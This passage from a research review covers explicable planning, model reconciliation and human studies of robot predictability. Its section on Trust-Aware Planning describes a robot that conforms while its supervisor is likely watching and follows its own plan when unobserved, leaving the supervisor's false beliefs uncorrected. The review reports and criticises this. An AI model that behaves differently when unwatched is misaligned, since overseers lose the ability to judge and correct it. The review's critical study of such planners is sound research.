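To see how people respond to such plans, Chakraborti and colleagues recruited 27 people to play the commander. Each participant saw routes on an out-of-date map and judged whether the routes were optimal. Participants gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation.

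When a route was suboptimal on their map, participants asked for an explanation roughly three-quarters of the time or more, at similar rates for the robot's optimal plans and for the balanced plans. So balanced plans seem to do little to prevent the initial surprise, although they shorten the explanation. The comparison includes only 12 responses to balanced plans, so it is weak evidence that the two rates are equal.

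Participants also asked for an explanation almost a third of the time when the route was fully explicable, because they couldn't always tell that it was the best route on their own map. These requests didn't come from a wrong estimate of the person's information, since the researchers knew exactly which map each person had.

### Actions that inform the observer

MEGA treats explanations as separate from the plan, but *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) makes them actions within it, each with a cost. The planner tracks the state of the world and the observer's beliefs about it, and an ordinary action can change both. For example, an observer who sees the robot open a door learns that it was unlocked, so the robot doesn't need to tell them.

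In another damaged building, the robot's best route has eight moves, each with a cost of 10. To justify it, the robot must report that one passage is clear and another is blocked. A second route, through a door that the commander believes is locked, has a total cost of 100 instead of 80, but the robot only has to report the blocked passage.

| Cost of each explanation | Best route, two explanations | Door route, one explanation |
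|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 101 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 280 | 200 |

The robot switches to the door when each explanation costs more than 20. If the designer penalises plans that look suboptimal instead of forbidding them, the robot may take the door route without explaining anything. The commander can then see that the plan works, but still wonders why the robot didn't use the blocked passage.

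This approach partly addresses the problem of false beliefs. At the cliff in case A, walking along the edge surprises the observer but also gives them evidence about the edge, so the agent can count some of the surprise as communication. This only works if the observer is watching and draws the right conclusion. In case B, no safe action can show that the edge is slippery, so the agent has to tell the observer.

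Including explanations in the plan also makes the search faster in most cases. On 75 standard planning problems, the new method solved 39 within the time limit, compared with 22 for the older method, a simplified MEGA search. The older method did slightly better in the Gripper domain, where the two models differed less than in most other domains.

### Conforming until the agent has earned trust

Over many tasks, the agent might conform at first and stop once people trust it. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) models this as an MDP whose states are the supervisor's levels of trust. Each level has a probability that the supervisor watches the robot. Trust rises by one level if the robot does what the supervisor expects, and it also rises if the robot follows its own optimal plan unobserved and succeeds. If the supervisor sees the robot following an unexpected plan,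 trust may fall, and the supervisor may stop the robot before it finishes.

With four levels of trust, most settings led to the same policy, in which the robot does what the supervisor expects at the two lower levels and follows the optimal plan at the two higher ones. Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds, with a different task at each trust level and a map that differed from the robot's. The table shows the cost of each plan to the robot and estimates, based on the three comparison groups, of how often people watched it.

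| Trust level | Expected plan | Optimal plan | Chance of being watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 72% |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 64% |
| 3 | 17 | 8 | 52% |
| 4 | 500 | 19 | 23% |

The trust-aware robot's average total cost, including the time people spent watching, was 156, compared with 3,170 for a robot that always conformed. Nearly all of this difference must come from the fourth task, where the expected plan costs 26 times as much as the optimal one. With only the other three tasks, ten rounds of conforming could have cost no more than about 200. The result shows that a robot shouldn't conform when doing so costs far more than the optimal plan, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary detours.

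Final trust averaged 0.74 out of 1 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that chose between the plans at random and 0.39 with one that always followed its optimal plan. Trust rose fastest with the robot that always did what people expected. These comparisons leave out people who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer. This filter is questionable because people who trust a robot have less reason to watch it, so the study may have excluded some of those who trusted it most.

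A supervisor who has only seen the robot follow expected routes has reason to trust it to keep doing so. But the trust-aware robot changes its behaviour when the supervisor is less likely to be watching, and it leaves their false belief about the map uncorrected. Zahedi and colleagues say their method assumes the robot's model is correct. If the model may be wrong, they suggest adding a large penalty for unobserved failures, so that the robot doesn't encourage more trust than it deserves.

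### When people want an explanation

Explaining every action would soon become a burden, so it helps to know which actions people want explained. Wang and colleagues asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The analysis used 120 responses and doesn't appear to account for repeated answers from the same person, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

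Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5.

| Content of the explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| Those circumstances plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action | 1.53 |

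The key circumstance in the dishwasher example is that the robot can't open the door with its hands full. In the ratings, people preferred being told the fact they were missing to getting a full account of the robot's beliefs, which supports the aim of model reconciliation.

However, "why" may not be the question people care about most. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and people rated their importance at 3.58 out of 5 on average. Questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, scored highest, at 4.01.

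Most of the scenes showed robots doing chores successfully, so they contained fewer surprises than Wang and colleagues' kitchen. The results still suggest that explaining a finished plan isn't enough. Someone watching an agent near a cliff may also want to know what happens if it slips. In case A it can't slip, and knowing this also makes its route look sensible.

Sometimes simply acknowledging a failure helps. In the puzzle study, Tabatabaei and colleagues compared three ways for the robot to respond after each failure. It carried on as if nothing had happened, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault and fixed it where possible. People rated both robots that acknowledged failures above the one that didn't, especially after the robot failed to pick up a piece or put one in the wrong place. The vaguer apology gave people almost no information, so part of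 the benefit seems to come from showing that the robot has noticed the failure.

### When the robot is the one that is wrong

Model reconciliation usually moves the person's beliefs towards the robot's. Besch and colleagues also let the user correct the robot, in this case a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why the arm can't pick up the greenish cup, a language model compares the question with the robot's list of known objects, the objects it currently detects and the actions it can perform. The robot gives the first mismatch as its explanation. It therefore needs to work out only the relevant difference between the user's model and its own, not everything the user believes.

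If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can tell it that the drawer is closed, and the robot corrects its record. If the robot hasn't detected an object, it can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained missing objects every time and unmet conditions for an action 78.8% of the time. Some of the errors came from terms specific to the robot. For example, it used a product name for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model interpreted as a shopping bag. Adding a short dictionary of such terms raised the accuracy for unmet conditions to 92.4%. The system's suggestions for recovering from a failed detection were right 78.1% of the time.

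The scores average the ratings of one of the researchers and the same language model that produced the answers. The two agreed closely, but neither was independent, and no users with impairments took part. Letting the user overwrite the robot's record is also risky near hazards. In case B, the observer would sincerely tell the agent that the edge is safe, and an agent that accepted the correction would lose the only information that keeps it from falling.

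## What the method assumes about people, and what studies with people found

The observer in case B is wrong about the edge but easy to model. They expect the agent to choose sensibly given what they believe, they don't change their mind, and they watch without intervening. Methods for explicable behaviour depend on real people being at least roughly like this.

### Expectations that come from planning

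Hanni and colleagues work out what the observer expects by finding the best policy in the observer's model. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) objects that people rarely have an explicit cost function in mind and don't necessarily repeat the robot's calculations. It suggests collecting examples of motion that a person would choose or endorse, and using them as evidence of what that person would find predictable.

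Gong and Zhang assume noisy rationality instead. In its usual form, the probability that the observer expects a route is proportional to exp(β × return), where β (beta) sets how reliably they favour routes with higher returns. In case A, the returns under the observer's beliefs are 90 for the far route, 82.6 for the middle and 50.1 for the edge. With β at 0.1, they expect the far route with a probability of 67% and the middle with 32%. With β at 1, they are almost certain of the far route. The same beliefs can therefore produce quite different expectations depending on β, which a designer has to choose or estimate.

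Whatever the value of β, the best route in the observer's model is the one they most expect. Noise can't represent someone who expects the middle route out of habit, so a method that calculates expectations from the observer's model would mispredict what this person expects. Learning from comparisons is less restrictive, because the derivation of the surrogate reward works for any expected policy, good or bad, as long as people's answers follow the assumed formula.

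Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Suppose the observer thinks the agent has a 0.2% chance of slipping at each exposed step of the middle route. That route's expected return is then 90.1, just above the far route's certain 90. An observer who cares only about average return will expect the agent to take the middle route, while a cautious one will expect the far route.

One experiment in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) tested this kind of error in teams. The robot's partner was either risk-seeking or risk-averse, and the robot's assumption about this was either right or wrong. With the wrong assumption, teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, both in simulation and with people. In the simulations, where the researchers had access to the partner's model, the robot's actions were also more surprising. The wrong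 assumption caused both the surprise and the poor results, so the experiment doesn't show that surprise itself harmed the team.

### Beliefs that change during the task

Gong and Zhang also assume that watching the agent does little to correct the observer's false beliefs. Other research suggests that people often learn from watching. *AToM* (2025) describes people who become more confident in a robot after seeing it consistently avoid collisions, and who then walk closer to it. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people who watched agents learn kept revising their ideas about the agents.

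Active explicable planning takes such changes into account. The planner starts with a set of models the observer might hold and a probability for each. With k facts that the observer might have wrong, there are 2ᵏ models. For each one, the planner lists the plans that cost little more than the best and gives the cheaper ones a higher probability. After every action, it works out which models of the robot fit that action, shifts the observer's probabilities towards them, and recalculates what the observer expects from the robot's new position. The score of a plan with T actions is

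score = (1/T) Σ b_t(M) P_M(a_t)

The sum runs over the steps t and the models M. b_t(M) is the probability that the observer holds model M at step t, and P_M(a_t) is the probability that someone with that model expects the robot's next action. The planner maximises this score minus a weighted plan cost.

Suppose a person is 90% sure that traffic is light. They expect a taxi to pick up a nearby passenger with probability 0.2 if traffic is light and 0.8 if it is heavy. The first nearby pick-up scores 0.26. If the person updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, a second scores 0.38 and a third 0.58. An agent that assumed fixed beliefs would score all three at 0.26 and might needlessly avoid a sensible plan.

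*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* illustrates the method with a robot that fetches four objects from a burning building. The supervisor expects the shortest route, but the robot has to avoid long corridors near the fire. Its optimal plan avoids one such corridor and later takes a short passage beside the flames, which might confuse a supervisor who has just concluded that the robot avoids fire. The active plan also avoids that passage, which makes it slightly suboptimal. The supervisor finds this consistent, but may wrongly conclude that the robot avoids all heat, when a short exposure is acceptable.

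Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Active Explicable Planning for Human-Robot Teaming*, tested the idea on 45 people, 15 for each of three plans. A robot collected objects of different value, and participants knew only the range of its travel costs. The optimal plan cost 18.2, the active plan 21, and a standard explicable plan, which assumed fixed beliefs, 29.4. After each action, participants predicted the rest of the plan. Their predictions were closest to the active plan at every step. Hanni and Zhang also asked whether each action was explicable, but based their conclusion on the predictions.

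A second study, with 60 people, used a taxi that had to collect four of eight guests. Distant guests paid double. Participants heard that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but the traffic was heavy.

| Plan | Distant and nearby guests | Payoff | Active explicability score | What people came to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 2 and 2 | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed |
| Standard explicable | 4 and 0 | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light traffic |
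| Active explicable | 1 and 3 | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy traffic |

The active plan gave up one point of payoff and left people with the right belief. The optimal plan alternated between distant and nearby guests, so it gave mixed signals. But the set-up made learning easy. The researchers told participants that the taxi knew about the traffic and asked them for their own estimate after every pick-up, which may have prompted them to reconsider.

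The scores in the table come from the planner's own formula, so they don't show that people found the active plan more explicable. Participants reported a lower workload with the active plan than with the optimal plan (p = 0.016). The difference in workload between the active plan and the standard explicable plan (p = 0.064) counted as significant only because the researchers used a threshold of 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05.

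The planner still assumes that the person watches every action and that the person's beliefs match one of the listed models. The number of models doubles with each uncertain fact, so its largest reported test, with four uncertain facts, had 16 models, and twenty facts would produce more than a million.

### A shared description of the world

Most methods assume that the agent and the observer have the same states and actions. Suppose the agent at the cliff has a sensor for damp rock, and takes the edge route when the rock is dry and the far route when it is damp. An observer who can't see whether the rock is damp sees the agent switch routes for no apparent reason.

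Learning is harder in the opposite case, when people care about something the robot's state doesn't record. If they care how close the robot passes to a child, but the state doesn't include where children are, the learning program can't distinguish some of their answers from random ones. Collecting more answers won't help, because the program has no variable that could explain them.

Methods that explain the robot's behaviour also need a shared description. Besch and colleagues assume that the robot's internal names have meanings in English, such as "mug_green" for a green mug. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that many modern systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human terms. They describe training a system to translate its explanations into an agreed vocabulary, but the translation could be wrong.

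### One observer who only watches

Two observers may expect different things. Suppose one gives the far, middle and edge routes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If a program pools their answers, the far route is chosen over the edge route as often as the reverse, so the program treats the two as equally expected, though neither observer does. The agent will then take whichever of the two earns more and surprise one of the observers.

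Gong and Zhang assume the person is only an observer. But someone who shares a space with a robot has their own goals, and can use accurate expectations of the robot to get their way. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), 11 people repeatedly crossed a room while a drone flew across their path. One version of the drone always gave way when a person came within a fixed distance. Another switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance. Over 25 crossings with each, the predictable drone spent significantly more time backing away than the random one.

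The researchers noticed that people insisted on going first more often as they got used to the predictable drone. That drone spent more time reversing in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant. The random drone may have done better partly because it was sometimes more assertive.

The same researchers had 20 people drive beside a simulated autonomous car, 30 times with each of three controllers in each of two settings. Participants learned to get round a predictable controller, and they also got round a version with random noise added to its actions. Only the controller that planned for people's changing beliefs kept its influence over how they drove.

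*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for a car that repeatedly has to merge into a lane. The controller estimates whether the other driver sees the car as assertive or defensive, then balances a penalty for seeming easy to exploit against a penalty for erratic behaviour. In a user study, people trusted it significantly more than controllers that kept their influence by being unpredictable, and it performed the task about as well.

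These results suggest a problem for explicable policies. If drivers expect an autonomous car to yield, a policy that meets their expectations will yield, and drivers may then cut in more often. A return floor would limit the resulting loss only if the agent's model included this reaction.

### Learning from people with biased beliefs

An agent rarely starts with the observer's model, so it usually has to learn what people expect. A 2021 workshop paper, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, treats this as learning from biased feedback. The biases come from people's beliefs about the agent's dynamics and from their own reward function. The paper combines both in one surrogate reward, an approach Gong and Zhang develop in full in their 2022 paper.

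The surrogate reward doesn't remove the bias. If people think brakes work normally on ice, the agent learns that they expect it to brake. Only the designer's reward counters this, and the reconciliation factor λ sets the balance between the two. Gong and Zhang therefore argue that the designer's reward should stay in place even if the agent could estimate the user's reward perfectly. They acknowledge that the agent will then sometimes ignore what users want, and that a practical system would have to explain why. They leave biases in people's reasoning, as opposed to their beliefs, for future work.

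People's ideas about a robot may also depend on what it looks like. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: a wheeled Toyota robot with one arm, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. Each person wrote the explanations they would expect from the robot for ten household actions. The researchers counted how many explanations referred to mental capacities such as knowing, wanting or seeing.

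The share was 64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Its correlation with human-like appearance was statistically significant but weak (ρ = 0.176, p = 0.018), and the researchers did not correct for the many correlations they tested. People attributed mental capacities to even the most machine-like robot in most of their explanations, but almost never mentioned feelings. They were more likely to mention sensors or scanning for the Toyota robot, and less likely to say that the user had asked for the action when the robot was more human-like.

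A surrogate reward learned from people watching one robot may therefore not suit a robot with a different body, even if both follow the same policy. The study supports this only indirectly, because it measured the explanations people expected when shown a picture, not the actions they expected from a moving robot.

### The sleet driving study

Gong and Zhang also tested the method on people, using their simulated car. When the car ahead slows down on the motorway, the agent can accelerate, brake, do nothing, or steer left or right. For the training phase, they recruited 15 people online, whose average age was 39, and paid each a dollar for about 20 minutes. One failed a check that asked about a clip of a collision.

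Participants first rated the importance of four driving features on a five-point scale. Distance to the car ahead averaged 4.57, staying in lane 3.78, average speed 3.42 and speed relative to nearby cars 3.28. The researchers turned these ratings into the designer's reward.

Twelve of the 14 valid participants expected braking to work well in sleet (95% confidence interval about 57% to 98%), so the bias was probably common in this group, but its exact extent is uncertain. Participants then compared pairs of clips, and the researchers used their answers to train an explicable agent with λ set to 2.0 and an agent that followed expectations alone. A third agent maximised the designer's reward.

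Another 15 people, with an average age of 38, watched the three agents drive in sleet and rated them from 1 to 10. Eleven gave valid responses.

| Agent | What it did | Average rating (standard deviation) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable | Braked, then changed lanes | 7.6 (2.4) | 11.0 |
| Expectation only | Braked and stayed in lane | 5.9 (2.2) | 9.6 |
| Return only | Changed lanes at once | 5.0 (2.3) | 11.9 |

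The explicable agent's return was about 8% below the best, and it got the highest rating. The agent that only braked came dangerously close to the car ahead. So on this problem, the explicable agent combined the two kinds of behaviour sensibly.

An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages could all be equal, found a significant difference (F(2,30) = 3.665, p = 0.037). This test treats the 33 ratings as though they came from 33 people, when 11 people each rated all three agents. This mistake could make the evidence look weaker or stronger than it is. If some people give higher marks than others overall, each person's ratings will tend to be positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, a test for repeated ratings would give a p-value of about 0.004. But people who like braking may mark down steering, which could make the correlation negative. With a correlation of −0.2,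 the p-value would be about 0.07.

A significant result also doesn't show which agents differ. If we treat the ratings as independent, as in the published test, the explicable agent's lead of 2.6 points over the return-only agent is fairly convincing. Its lead of 1.7 points over the expectation-only agent is less convincing, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

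The return-only agent got the lowest rating even though participants' priorities had shaped its reward, which Gong and Zhang take as further evidence that people misjudged the brakes. There are simpler explanations. The priorities came from a different group, who had normal driving in mind. The raters may also dislike a sudden swerve whatever they believe about the brakes, and slowing down before changing lanes looks careful on any road. Asking the raters how well they thought the brakes worked would have helped separate these explanations.

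It is also unclear whether the study measured what people expected. The paper says participants chose which behaviour was more expected, but its appendix says they chose the one they preferred. The paper also says the researchers used active selection to choose the pairs of behaviours, while the appendix says they picked the pairs by hand. Hand-picking could affect what the agent learns, especially with so few participants.

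The raters only watched recordings. They didn't have to predict the car's next move, decide whether to rely on it, or work with it, so their ratings are not evidence of better teamwork.

### Looking for better teamwork

bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, studied people who did work with an agent. In a video game, 62 students each teamed up with an artificial partner to herd between three and five cows into a circle. All the partners moved in the same way and differed only in how they chose the next cow. One followed rules that the researchers had derived from human players. Another had learned by playing with copies of itself, and a third by playing with the rule-based agent.

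The researchers measured how closely each player's choices and routes matched those of human pairs in an earlier experiment. The rule-based partner matched them most closely, and the partner trained by self-play matched them least. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule-based partner's routes overlapped with typical human routes by 0.118 more than the self-play partner's did.

The partner made little difference to how the students played. Their routes didn't differ significantly between the three groups, and their choice of cows differed only in trials with five cows. In those trials, students with the rule-based partner played more like human pairs than students whose partner had trained with the rule-based one. But the students with the rule-based partner did not differ from those with the self-play partner, which was the least human-like. This pattern is hard to explain if human-like behaviour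 was what helped.

The researchers suggest that rules derived from people work well as a basis for artificial teammates, but they did not report how much people trusted their partners or how quickly the teams finished. A partner that behaves like an average person may also not match what a particular student expects of a machine.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) measures understanding more directly, by having participants learn how a robot behaves and then predict its actions in settings they haven't seen. In one task, a taxi robot delivers a package on a small grid, gains points for passing recharging stations and loses points for crossing mud. To predict its route on a new map, participants have to work out what it is trying to achieve.

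An explicable agent could do well on familiar maps and badly on new ones. Suppose λ is 1 in case A and the score is the observer's expected return, so the agent takes the far route. If the far route grows from 10 steps to 13, its return falls to 87 in both models. The observer still expects the agent to take it, because the middle route is worth only 82.6 in their model. But the agent's combined total is now 174 for the far route and 174.6 for the middle, so it takes the middle route and the observer's prediction is wrong.
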